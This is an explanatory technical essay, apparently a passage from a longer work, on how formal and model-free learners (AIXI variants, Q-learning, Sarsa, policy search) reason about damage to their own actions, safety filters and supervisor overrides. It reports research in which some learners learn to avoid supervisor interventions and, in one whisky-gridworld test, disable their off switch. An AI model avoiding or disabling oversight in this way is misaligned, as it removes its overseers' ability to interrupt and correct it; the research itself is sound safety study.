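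The main drawback is that there is no standard choice of oracle. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle has to divide the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so q, the probability assigned to 1, can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. For a program that never outputs anything, q can be anything from 0 to 1. Two agents with the same prior weights can therefore hold different beliefs if they use different oracles.

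The choice of reflective oracle also affects which worlds the class contains. Wyeth and colleagues note that any probability distribution, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle, so not all reflective oracles are limit-computable. They leave open whether reflective oracles are the only natural way to get a grain of truth.

This freedom is probably tolerable for a single agent that models itself and its environment because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, the arbitrary shares do not stop the agent's predictions from converging to the truth in computable environments. The results about games are less secure because they require all the players to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify for real agents, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

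Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle that avoids the arbitrary shares. It answers questions only about the predictions of one universal mixture and leaves out the probability that a program never produces its next output. In exchange, all agents that use the oracle must have the same prior, and each can consult it only a limited number of times per action, which rules out optimal planning over an infinite future. Meulemans and colleagues also do not know whether a given prior determines a unique oracle of this kind.

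Neither oracle limits how much computation an agent can do. Wyeth and Hutter see this as the serious limitation of reflective AIXI, and say it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

A better hypothesis class does not fix the solvent example either. Reflective AIXI keeps AIXI's planner, so with a log of movements it still values the solvent at 6. It could use an oracle to find out exactly how often the motors will idle, but its planning formula does not use that number.

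### Agents that the environment computes

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism: a formal theory of naturalized induction* (2021) addresses the general problem of naturalized induction directly, whereas Joint AIXI modifies an existing agent. Wyeth and Hutter class Kosoy's theory as a more extreme departure from Hutter's framework and leave it out of their comparison.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory inside the environment. At each step it proposes its next version, and the environment determines what that version will be. The environment might leave the proposal intact, damage it or erase it. Unlike AIXI, such an agent can in principle predict that engineers will rewrite its code.

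At this first stage, a separate machine with unlimited power still runs the agent's code. In the second stage the environment runs it too, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides. If πₜ is the agent's complete state at step t, its value is:

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ(πₜ) ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here ρ is the probability that the environment produces a given next state, u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is a discount. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among all programs up to a fixed length.

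Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to the states of their neighbours. The agent starts as a square block of cells containing a pattern called its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives, and moving patterns from outside the block can destroy it. The best agent is the starting block whose heart survives longest on average. The agent has no separate channels for actions and percepts, and the boundary between it and the rest of the grid may soon disappear.

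This framework handles the solvent correctly. As before, this is derived from the definitions. Suppose ρ gives weight w to the hypothesis that the solvent causes damage. A program that uses the solvent and then tries to work is worth 6 − 4w, and a program that leaves it alone and works is worth 5, as the Bayesian robot calculated at the start. If the task repeats, the candidates also include programs that try the solvent and stop using it after failures.

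The improvement comes partly from how the formula maximizes, not only from the prior. AIXI's formula takes a new maximum at every step, as if the agent were certain to still be working and able to choose. Orseau and Ring's formula takes a single maximum, over initial programs, and then averages over whatever the environment does to the agent.

The remaining maximum represents the designers' choice of program. Orseau and Ring say that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, make a genuine choice, and that the programmers are also part of the environment. The theory does not explain how an agent should reason about itself. It ranks programs by their results, so the best program handles self-reference to whatever extent is useful in its environment.

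The ranking also depends on ρ, which has to describe the universe the agent will run in. Orseau and Ring say we have very little insight into ρ, and they suggest a universal distribution biased by whatever we know about the world. That distribution would then include the designer's assumptions about damage, as w did for the Bayesian robot.

Because the environment contains the agent's code, its rewards can also depend on which agent is acting. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1, so no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the framework seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but think it may assume too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

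## Keeping the prior and changing the rule: AIXI that recomputes its past choices

Joint AIXI and reflective AIXI can predict their own actions, but with a log of movements they still value the solvent at 6. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter have also proposed a different repair, which keeps AIXI's hypothesis class, prior and planning formula and changes only which past actions the agent reasons from. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025), Wyeth calls the resulting agent hardened AIXI, after the hardening that protects electronics from radiation.

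He illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, an example he credits to Samuel Alexander. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. Ordinary AIXI would never learn to avoid these rooms. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

### A gap in AIXI's definition

Hutter defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward under its mixture. This determines what AIXI does after any history it could bring about itself. Suppose AIXI always selects "work" after exposure to the solvent. If its motors always obeyed, the log could never contain "idle" at that point, so what AIXI would do after an "idle" entry would not affect its expected reward. Wyeth and Hutter note in a footnote that an optimal policy may ignore the planning formula after a history like this.

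The usual way to fill the gap is to apply the planning formula anyway, using the actions in the log. Wyeth compares this to AIXI watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. AIXI learns from the friend's bad moves how the game responds to them, but has no reason to think that its own moves will go wrong.

Hardened AIXI ignores the log. It starts again from the first cycle and works out what it would have chosen, given the percepts it received:

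a*ₜ = AIXI's choice after the history a*₁ e₁ … a*ₜ₋₁ eₜ₋₁

Here eₜ is the percept in cycle t. The agent then plans from a history that combines these recomputed choices with the real percepts. It has to break ties between equally good actions in a fixed way so that it can work out which one it picked.

For example, the commuter misses her exit one morning in five. The drive takes 25 minutes if she takes the exit and 35 if she misses it. If she treats the missed exits as someone else's driving, she expects 25 minutes whenever she plans to take the exit. If she remembers that she meant to take it every time, she expects 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 35 = 27 minutes, so she prefers a 26-minute road with no exit to miss.

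As long as the motors carry out the chosen actions, the log and the recomputed choices are identical, so hardened AIXI and AIXI with the usual extension behave identically. AIXI's definition therefore doesn't determine which of the two is the real AIXI.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues study a similar gap in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They call two agents traditionally equivalent if they choose the same action after every history they could produce. They prove that such agents can still earn different rewards if the environment simulates them in histories they would never produce.

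Alexander and colleagues also propose a "reality check", which Wyeth considers analogous to hardened AIXI. The agent compares the recorded actions with those it would have taken. If they differ, it acts as if it were dreaming and repeats its first action from then on. In the environments they consider, a mismatch occurs only in simulations, because the agent's real actions always match its choices.

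A mismatch can occur with the solvent. If the robot's first action was to use the solvent, the reality check would make it choose the solvent at the start of every later trial. Hardened AIXI instead replaces the mismatched action with the one it would have chosen and continues planning.

### The corruption function

To prove something about hardened AIXI, Wyeth describes the interference with a corruption function, f. It gives the probability that the agent executes action a′ when it intends action a:

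f(a′ₜ | a′₁…a′ₜ₋₁, aₜ, e₁…eₜ₋₁)

The probability can depend on earlier executed actions and percepts. When the exposed robot intends to work, f gives "work" a probability of 0.2 and "idle" a probability of 0.8. If it intends to idle, it idles with probability 1.

Unlike Langlois and Everitt's function, f cannot depend on the agent's whole policy, so it cannot describe a supervisor who simulates the agent first.

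If μ is the original environment, we can build an extended environment, μ_f, that contains the interference:

μ_f(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = the sum, over all possible executed actions a′₁…a′ₜ, of μ(e₁…eₜ | a′₁…a′ₜ) × f(a′₁ | …) × … × f(a′ₜ | …)

We list every way the interference could have changed the actions, multiply the probability of each by the probability that the original environment would then respond with these percepts, and add up the results. For example, if the exposed robot intends to work, the probability of a reward of 5 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.

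In Wyeth's video-game comparison, a friend in another room now sometimes hacks into the game and changes which buttons the player has pressed. The player sees this as part of how the game behaves.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth's theorem says that hardened AIXI, acting in μ while f corrupts its actions, receives any given sequence of percepts with the same probability as an uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f. The proof is short:

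1. Take any sequence of percepts. Hardened AIXI's intended actions depend only on these percepts, so they are a*₁…a*ₜ whatever the motors did.
2. Take one possible sequence of executed actions. The probability that f turns the intended actions into these, and that μ then produces the percepts, is one term of the sum that defines μ_f.
3. Add up these terms over all possible executed actions. The total is μ_f(e₁…eₜ | a*₁…a*ₜ).
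4. An uncorrupted AIXI in μ_f that receives the same percepts also chooses a*₁…a*ₜ, because that is how we defined these actions. The probability of the percepts is therefore μ_f(e₁…eₜ | a*₁…a*ₜ) here too.

The proof does not work for the usual extension. Step 1 fails because the extension's intended actions depend on the log, and therefore on what the motors did.

Because percepts include rewards, both agents in the theorem also have the same expected reward. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is in AIXI's hypothesis class. Wyeth takes this to show that hardened AIXI deals with computable corruption optimally.

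Hardened AIXI acts "optimally" only in the sense that it does as well under corruption as AIXI does in μ_f. A version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy, including a foolish one. If AIXI would begin by trying something harmful in μ_f, then so will hardened AIXI.

In one extreme case, the corruption always swaps two actions. For example, the robot's wires might be crossed, so that "work" makes it idle and "idle" makes it work. Hardened AIXI can learn this and select "idle" to work. Wyeth contrasts it with a later design that predicts its own actions and plans one step ahead. That agent would select "work" and end up idling. Wyeth finds the later agent's choice fairly reasonable, because he thinks a decision theory should tell us which action we want to occur.

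### The same record, read in two ways

In the earlier case with two hypotheses, harmless and damaging, the damage hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/5, and AIXI values the solvent at 5.2 and tries it. Suppose the log records movements and the motors idle on the first trial.

As before, AIXI with the usual extension learns nothing from "solvent, idle" and uses the solvent again. Eventually the motors happen to work as commanded, and the log records "solvent, work" with a reward of 5. That reward had a probability of 1 under the harmless hypothesis and 0.2 under the damage hypothesis, so the weight of the damage hypothesis falls to 1/21 and the value of the solvent rises to about 5.8. A second success raises it to 5.96. The value approaches 6 because AIXI treats the occasional successes as evidence of safety and learns nothing from the failures.

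Hardened AIXI reads the first trial as "solvent, work", followed by no reward. That rules out the hypothesis that the solvent is harmless, so the value of the solvent drops to 2 and the robot stops using it.

Both agents started with the same hypotheses and weights and received the same percepts, so their different values come entirely from the rule for reading past actions.

A designer could get the same result with an accurate log of commands. Recomputing is more useful when the solvent might damage the log, since hardened AIXI can reconstruct the commands from its percepts. It still needs an accurate record of those percepts.

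In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) put the choice in the value function instead. One version, which they call self-corruption aware, calculates the value of adopting a policy now when the world may change that policy later. The unaware version assumes that the agent will follow the policy forever. If we treat the solvent as a change to the robot's policy, the plan "use the solvent, then work" is worth 2 to an aware agent and 6 to an unaware one, even if both know exactly what the solvent does.

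Hardened AIXI gets the answer 2 while still assuming that its future self will choose the best action. It can do this because it maximises over intended actions and treats their failure as part of the environment.

### Would it drop an anvil on itself?

Critics of AIXI have long worried that it might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens. Wyeth argues that hardened AIXI can learn to avoid this. Before giving it powerful actuators, engineers let it observe the world while they interfere harmlessly with its computer, for instance with electrodes. The agent sees its arm move in ways that differ from its recomputed choices. The interference obeys the laws of physics, so an agent that already has a good model of physics needs few extra bits to describe how physical events in its computer alter its actions. The same description predicts that crushing the computer would permanently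 corrupt the agent's actions and might end its rewards forever.

This argument depends on the harmless interference. Until the first corrupted action, hardened AIXI behaves exactly like AIXI with the usual extension, so if one would drop the anvil, the other would too. Recomputing alone doesn't protect the agent, but it lets the agent learn from the engineers' tests.

The agent also has to generalise from electrodes to anvils, but a hypothesis in which only electrodes cause trouble would fit the tests equally well. Wyeth relies on Ockham's razor, arguing that once an agent knows physics, it should be simpler to apply the same laws to its computer than to make electrodes a special case. This is plausible, but like the earlier dispute between Bensinger and his commenters, it depends on program lengths that nobody has calculated.

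Wyeth's argument also assumes that the agent can see its own executed actions. The equivalence theorem doesn't require this assumption, and in the solvent example the rewards alone are enough to reach a value of 2. But the missing reward could mean either that the motors idled or that the solvent ruined whatever the robot was making. The solvent's value is 2 in both cases, but only the first explanation gives the robot a reason to worry about other things that could reach its controller. A camera pointed at the motors would show whether they had idled.

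The last requirement is a very good approximation of AIXI. A robot with one second to think might choose a poor route. If it later recomputes that choice with a minute to think, it finds a better route, and its wheels appear to have taken a route it didn't choose. Wyeth says that some approximations might therefore conclude that more computing power reduces interference, and try to get more computing power. He hasn't been able to prove this, because the approximations may not stabilize.

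Recomputing past choices is also slow. Wyeth estimates that at step t it multiplies the time the approximation takes to settle on an answer by about t. A robot that makes one decision per second has 86,400 earlier choices to recompute after a day.

### Pain and upgrades

Commenters on Wyeth's proposal were sceptical of Hutter's comparison with human dualists. One pointed out that some people who can't feel pain go blind after poking themselves in the eye, and others lose legs to infected sores they didn't notice.

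Wyeth replied that Hutter probably didn't have such people in mind. He said that engineers would have to protect an AIXI without a pain signal until it knew enough to protect its own hardware. He still expects a sufficiently intelligent agent that has gone through his training to protect itself without pain sensors.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could explain to AIXI what its body is, because AIXI starts out considering every computable world. Wyeth answered that nobody has to, because designers must connect the reward to something anyway and can connect it to sensors in the robot's body. AIXI would receive pain signals from these sensors long before it knew what they meant, and would learn to avoid them as its model of the world improved.

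The commenter also objected that an approximation of AIXI could predict the effects of losing computing power fairly well, but not of gaining a lot of it. It couldn't work out what a version of itself ten times as intelligent would do, especially if that version then upgraded itself again. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and called it an open question whether hardened AIXI can pursue more computing power.

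### Embedded, or badly wired?

Hardened AIXI seems to be in a similar position to a driver with a faulty steering wheel, who can learn when the car won't respond to her steering without ever thinking of herself as part of the car. It learns that physical events can come between its choices and its actions, but Wyeth says it cannot literally believe that its choices depend on its computer.

Christiano's worry that AIXI would decide its choices have no effect arises here too. Wyeth answers that a physical model of the computer sometimes mispredicts the agent's actions, while the recomputed choices always match them unless someone interferes. A physical model that gives each correct action a probability of 0.99 would lose a 10,000-bit advantage in length after about 700,000 actions. The agent can also combine the two kinds of prediction, relying on its choices in normal conditions and on physics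 during brain surgery, so that it believes it controls its actions exactly when it does.

For hazards like the solvent, this is as good as knowing that it is a machine. The difference may matter when the agent has to learn from others, as in the example of the stranger and the drug. Wyeth suspects that hardened AIXI can learn that it is embedded only when something interferes with its own performance, and perhaps not just from seeing that computers exist. He can't think of a case where this would cause trouble in practice. One possible case is watching identical robots use the solvent and then idle. Hardened AIXI would heed that warning if the programs in its class that apply the same damage to its own motors were short enough.

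Wyeth also says that hardened AIXI can't do anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists to observe anything. For example, a robot that has survived every accident so far should remember that it could not have observed a fatal one. Wyeth is unsure whether this limitation matters outside philosophy.

Damage to the planner itself is a clearer problem, because the corruption function changes actions but not the process that chooses them. Suppose the solvent permanently rewired the planner to prefer idling. The rewired planner would then recompute its past choices, conclude that it had always meant to idle after exposure, and find no mismatch. Everitt and Hutter can describe such damage because their version of the corruption function turns one whole policy into another.

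Hardened AIXI also treats a supervisor like the solvent. If a supervisor stops the robot with probability 0.8 whenever it enters a certain room, the robot can learn that its commands often fail there, and it will stay out if it can get more reward elsewhere. Everitt and Hutter note that unaware agents are easier to correct because they are indifferent to their designers changing them, but that correcting such an agent may not correct any helpers it has built to pursue its goals.

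## Q-learning, Sarsa and policy search: the update target decides

Hardened AIXI handles the solvent correctly by inferring which commands it gave and comparing them with the results. A model-free learner has no hypotheses to revise in this way. In February 2021, Langlois and Everitt worked out how several standard learning rules behave when something can change an agent's actions. Some of these learners come to avoid damage, but others never do, however often they suffer it.

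### Two policies in one agent

Langlois and Everitt call their model a modified-action Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a probability for each possible next state, a reward function and a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards. The modified version adds their function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that the agent executes each action. Rewards and next states depend on the executed action.

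An agent in such a process has a virtual policy, which describes the actions it selects, and an empirical policy, which describes the actions it executes. For example, if the exposed robot always selects work, it executes work only one time in five. The best virtual policy is the one that yields the most reward after P has altered the actions.

The learner does not see P. At each step it supplies a policy, then observes the executed action, the reward and the next state. Unless stated otherwise, it records each reward under the executed action, like AIXI with a log of movements.

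### Four update targets

Suppose a learner has just executed an action, received a reward R and arrived in state s′. It now needs a target for its estimate of that action. Three of the learners use a target of this kind, and the fourth judges whole policies:

| Learner | Target |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | R + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′ |
| Virtual Sarsa | R + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is drawn from the policy |
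| Empirical Sarsa | R + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action executed in s′ |
| Policy search | The total return, credited to the policy as a whole |

Sarsa is named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. In the textbook version, the agent always executes the next action that its policy selects. If the executed action can differ from the selected one, the algorithm can be generalised in two ways, so the table lists a virtual and an empirical version.

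The commuter who misses her exit one morning in five could use any of these methods to estimate her driving time. She needs 15 minutes to reach the exit, then 10 more if she takes it or 20 more if she misses it. With Q-learning, she adds the best time she has recorded for the rest of the drive, 10 minutes. With virtual Sarsa, she adds the time for taking the exit, because that is what she plans to do. Both methods give 25 minutes. With empirical Sarsa, she adds 10 minutes on mornings when she took the exit and 20 when she missed it, so her estimate averages 27. With policy search, she follows one plan for a month, times every trip from door to door, and also averages 27.

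For policy search, Langlois and Everitt use an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of a policy and moves towards those with higher returns. If nothing interferes with the agent's actions, all four methods target the same best policy.

### What each learner converges to

Q-learning's estimates stop changing on average when they satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average, over next states s′, of max(a′) Q(s′, a′)

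P does not appear in it, because the reward and the next state depend on the executed action, which the learner has recorded, and the maximum covers every action, however rarely the agent manages to execute it. So the solution is the same as in a world without self-change. The proof is two lines long, but Langlois and Everitt count this among their more significant results because it holds for any function P, including one that depends on the whole policy.

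Virtual Sarsa averages over the actions its policy might select instead of taking a maximum, and it keeps shifting the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates. If the estimates and the policy both converge, the policy selects the action with the highest estimate, and by a standard theorem such a policy is optimal. P is again absent, so the policy is optimal for a world without self-change.

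Empirical Sarsa averages over executed actions, so P enters its equation. For any fixed policy, it correctly estimates the expected return from executing an action now when later actions remain subject to change. But the learner then selects the action with the highest estimate, as if the agent were certain to execute it. Empirical Sarsa therefore accounts for changes to later actions but not to the current one.

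Policy search avoids this mistake because it compares policies only by the returns they actually produce. A policy that maximises its actual return is by definition best for the modified process.

Langlois and Everitt prove one general convergence theorem and apply it to the three learners that use tables. The theorem requires the following:

- The rule that picks the next action for the target has to settle down.
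- A fixed point has to exist, which is a set of estimates that the updates leave unchanged on average.
- For each entry in the table, the step sizes have to add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number.

A step size of 1/n at the nth update of an entry meets the last condition. The steps are large enough in total to overcome any starting value, but shrink fast enough for chance variations to average out. The estimates then converge because a target's expected error is at most about γ times the largest error in the table, so repeated updates shrink the errors towards zero.

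Q-learning and virtual Sarsa always have a fixed point. Empirical Sarsa converges only if it has one. Both versions of Sarsa also have to reduce their exploration to zero over time. There is no matching theorem for the evolution strategy, which searches locally and so can get stuck at a policy that is better than its neighbours but not the best.

The condition on step sizes also means that the agent must execute every action in every state infinitely often. Selecting actions at random now and then normally ensures this, but self-change can prevent it. Suppose the solvent made the motors idle every time. The robot would never execute "work" while exposed, so that entry would keep its starting value. If the entry started at 0, Q-learning would value the solvent at 1 + 0 = 1 and avoid it. If it started at 5, Q-learning would value the solvent at 1 + 5 = 6 and use it forever. Here the starting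 table acts as a prior that no experience can correct.

### A case with no fixed point

Langlois and Everitt use an example with one state and three actions to show that empirical Sarsa can lack a fixed point. Suppose a robot is finishing a part. It can deliver the part for a reward of 2 or scrap it for a reward of −2, and either action ends the task. It can also polish the part for a reward of 1 and then choose again. The discount factor is 0.9. A supervisor who can read the policy makes the robot scrap the part if the policy is certain to polish, and otherwise leaves the robot alone.

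If the policy always delivers, polishing once before delivering is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is better than 2, so the robot should start polishing. Polishing remains better as long as the policy's probability of polishing is below 1. But if the policy is certain to polish, the supervisor will intervene at the next choice, and polishing is worth only 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. Delivering is then better, so no policy is optimal according to the values estimated under it.

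If the robot keeps exploring, picking a random action 10% of the time as the table learners do in Langlois and Everitt's experiments, it is never certain to polish. The supervisor therefore never intervenes, so the robot has no interventions to learn from, and its estimate for polishing settles at 6.25. If someone then switches exploration off, the supervisor makes the robot scrap the next part.

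### Why "on-policy" does not predict the answer

*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributed the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy, arguing that on-policy learners adapt to the deficiencies of their own policies.

Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample. It counts as on-policy because its target uses the next action selected by its current policy rather than the maximum over the table. But it learns from the actions the policy selects, even when the agent executes different ones. As exploration fades, the policy almost always selects the action with the highest estimate, so the target is almost always the same as Q-learning's and virtual Sarsa ends up with the same values.

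Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are on-policy too, and they can also differ from each other. Consider again the robot with crossed wires, which idles when it selects "work" and works when it selects "idle". Suppose the wires are crossed only in one room, where working earns 5 and idling earns 0. All three learners below are on-policy:

| Learner | Value of entering the room | Selects in the room | Earns |
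|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Sarsa | 5 | "Work" | 0 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0 | "Work" | 0 |
| Policy search | 5 | "Idle" | 5 |

Virtual Sarsa is wrong about the room and about what to select there. Empirical Sarsa correctly predicts that it will get no reward there, and stays out if it can get more elsewhere, but it does not learn to select "idle". Policy search does learn to select "idle", because it credits the reward to the policy that selected it.

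### The solvent, learned four ways

Suppose the robot uses the solvent on ten trials and always intends to work afterwards, but the motors idle on eight trials and work on two. In the exposed state, the robot therefore records eight rewards of 0 under "idle" and two rewards of 5 under "work". Its estimates become 0 for "idle" and 5 for "work".

Q-learning adds the higher estimate to the solvent's immediate reward, which gives a target of 1 + 5 = 6. Virtual Sarsa draws the next action from the policy, which always outputs "work", and also gets 6. Empirical Sarsa uses a target of 1 + 0 on the eight trials when the robot idled and 1 + 5 on the two when it worked, for an average of 2. Policy search adds up the rewards within each trial, averages the totals, and also gets 2.

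| Learner | Solvent | No solvent | Learned choice | Average return earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 6 | 5 | Use it | 2 |
| Virtual Sarsa | 6 | 5 | Use it | 2 |
| Empirical Sarsa | 2 | 5 | Leave it | 5 |
| Policy search | 2 | 5 | Leave it | 5 |

These values hold once exploration has stopped. If virtual Sarsa keeps picking a random action 10% of the time, it intends to work on only 95% of trials, so it values the solvent at 5.75 and doing without at 4.75, and still uses the solvent.

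The Q-learning robot expects a return of 6 from the solvent but gets 2 on average. It has enough reward data to detect the error, but it never compares its estimate with the total return from a trial. It corrects its estimate for the solvent using its estimate for "work", which is accurate for the times when the robot really works.

This shortcut makes Q-learning efficient because the algorithm can use what it learns about a state to value every route there, whereas policy search has to test complete policies. In another of Langlois and Everitt's experiments, the evolution strategy needed orders of magnitude more training data than the other learners. They remark that efficient learning algorithms often make assumptions about the structure of the world and then choose policies that suit those assumptions. Q-learning assumes that the agent will be able to execute its best action.

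*Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the model as a causal graph, notes that ignoring how overrides work is generally suboptimal. It also points out that an agent can take account of how overrides work when it chooses its policy, but has to make each decision before it knows whether an override will occur.

### Recording the intended action

Now suppose the robot records each reward under the action it selected. As we saw at the start, "work" in the exposed state then earns 1 on average, and Q-learning values the solvent at 2. Virtual and empirical Sarsa also value it at 2. They become the same algorithm, because the next recorded action is always the one the policy selected. Policy search is unaffected because it never used the record of individual actions.

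| Recorded action | Q-learning | Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa | Policy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Intended | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

So the choice of target matters for the solvent only if the robot records executed actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* asked whether someone could design off-policy algorithms as robust to limited self-modification as on-policy ones. For a case like this, ordinary Q-learning is enough if the designer changes what the robot records.

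The change works because it turns the damage into an ordinary fact about the environment. Let c(a′ | s, a) be the probability that the robot executes a′ when it selects a in state s. We can then define a new reward for selecting an action:

R′(s, a) = the sum, over all actions a′, of c(a′ | s, a) × R(s, a′)

For "work" in the exposed state, this is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1. We can average the next-state probabilities the same way. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent always "executes" the action it selects, so the usual Q-learning theorems apply.

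This requires c to depend only on the state and the selected action. If a supervisor first simulates what the robot would do somewhere else, the reward for selecting "work" changes whenever the robot's policy there changes. The reward could be 5 this week and 0 next week, so no single number is correct for that entry in the table.

Like AIXI with a log of commands, the robot also needs an accurate record of its intentions.

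### The whisky experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the four learners on a smaller version of the whisky-and-gold task, with a grid four cells wide and two high instead of six by three. As in the original, drinking the whisky makes most later moves random. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so Langlois and Everitt made 80% of them go left or down, away from the gold. The learners recorded the actions that were actually executed.

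| Learner | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | No |
| Policy search | No |

The main text reports 15 training runs for each learner and results after 100 million steps, but an appendix gives 10 runs of 10 million steps. Each learner's final policies agreed across all runs. This is good evidence that the theory describes what the algorithms do, but only in small worlds where a learner can store a separate number for each state and action. The theorems don't cover the neural networks that most current systems use.

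The learning rules that don't account for damage also don't account for interruption. In a companion test, the two learners that drank the whisky left their off switch alone, while the other two disabled it.

### Filters and overrides in later work

Later researchers have mostly extended these ideas to larger systems instead of repeating the whisky test. Much of their work concerns safety filters, programs that check each action an agent selects and replace it if it is dangerous. Formally, a filter is another kind of action modification, but its designers want the agent to accept it.

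*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) treats the filter as part of the environment, which amounts to recording the intended action. The paper proves that any learning algorithm that converges in standard decision processes also converges in the filtered one. The learned policy, run through the same filter, does as well as the best safe policy. The proof assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would take the agent out of the region where it can stay safe. It also assumes that the filter never changes and responds only to the current state and the selected action.

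A designer could also treat the filter as part of the policy. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, prove that both choices have the same optimal values. This is consistent with the solvent example, where recording a different action changed Q-learning's answer from 2 to 6, because Markgraf and colleagues also pass the next action in the update target through the filter when they put it in the policy. Their target never uses the value of an action that the filter would block, so it resembles empirical Sarsa's.

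Even when the optimal values agree, a learner may have trouble reaching them. Suppose a filter limits a vehicle to 50 km/h, the best speed is 40, and the policy currently outputs 90. An output of 80 would also produce 50, so lowering the output slightly brings no benefit. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. If the filter is part of the environment, the estimated value is the same for every output above 50. If it is part of the policy, small changes to such an output don't change the filtered speed. In both cases, a learner that improves its policy by following the gradient gets a gradient of zero.

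In their experiments, aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy, though suitable corrections could remove the disadvantage. A common remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the difference between the requested and executed actions. The penalty gives the learner a reason to request 80 instead of 90, but it also changes the goal by giving the agent a reason to avoid interventions as such.

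Which action is recorded also affects larger learners. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares several kinds of record on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five widely used algorithms with ten runs each. Recording the intended action with a penalty for interventions worked best. Recording the executed action helped when the filter substituted the closest safe action, but hurt performance when it substituted a random safe one. This harm was especially clear for PPO, an on-policy method that assumes its data come from its current policy. A random substitute is often an action that the policy would hardly ever have selected.

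*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) gives similar advice. On-policy methods have to store the intended action, while off-policy methods can store either that or the action executed after filtering. A designer can therefore use the on-policy label to decide what to record for these methods, but not to predict how a learner will treat damage.

The same choice arises with other robots even when there is no damage or danger. *SmoothRL* (2026) covers robots that keep moving while a program computes their next actions, so the executed action can differ from the one the policy just produced. Its method evaluates the executed action, and when a human operator takes over, it records her commands in the same way.

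An agent that learns with a modification in place can also come to depend on it. In tests of *CBF-RL* (2025), a method for training robots with safety filters, a policy trained only with a filter performed well with it and much worse without it. A similar problem can arise in the solvent example if a mechanic seals the controller, making the solvent harmless. A Q-learning robot that recorded intended actions still values the solvent at 2 and has to try it again to learn that its value is now 6. A robot that recorded executed actions has valued it at 6 all along. Its estimates ignore the damage, which is useful if the modification is temporary, such as a supervisor who is present only during training.

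### When the policy has a memory

Many current systems use policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Langlois and Everitt tested one of these, REINFORCE, in a separate experiment and report that it behaves differently from the other learners, but they leave an exact account to future work. In the solvent example, REINFORCE should learn to avoid the solvent, because its update for the choice at step 1 uses the complete return that follows, which averages 2 with the solvent and 5 without it.

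*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the modified-action model to agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment. The agent steers a simulated drone past other aircraft. Because its sensors miss things, it uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of what it has seen. A supervisor sometimes takes over the steering temporarily.

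The drone is trained with PPO, and the training treats intended and executed actions differently. During an override, the policy continues to propose turns, but these proposals get no direct credit or blame for what happens. A second network, the critic, predicts returns and learns from what the drone actually did. Turns that the policy chose before the override still get credit for what happens during it. The drone could therefore learn to avoid situations that lead to overrides that reduce its return, as empirical Sarsa does. Here, however, overrides start at random times, so the drone cannot prevent them.

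Standard recurrent agents trained this way still had more collisions after they regained control. The override had taken the drone along a path its policy would not have chosen, and the observations from that path had altered the network's memory. Conrad and colleagues then gave the network two more inputs, the turn it had last proposed and a signal for whether the supervisor had replaced it. They also tried three ways of processing these inputs separately from the drone's other observations. The best version had 74% fewer collisions after overrides than the standard recurrent agent, and did no worse when nobody intervened.

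The standard agent had trained with the same kinds of overrides and the same rule for assigning credit, so the update target cannot explain the improvement. An agent that sees the whole state can choose well after an override without knowing that one occurred, but an agent that relies on memory may need to know which of its past actions were its own.

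## When the environment reads the policy: Newcomb's problem for learners

The solvent comes between the action an agent selects and the action it carries out. Other environments never touch the agent but respond to how it makes its choices. For example, an interviewer might reject an applicant because the applicant would steal if hired.

### A robot that has to show its program

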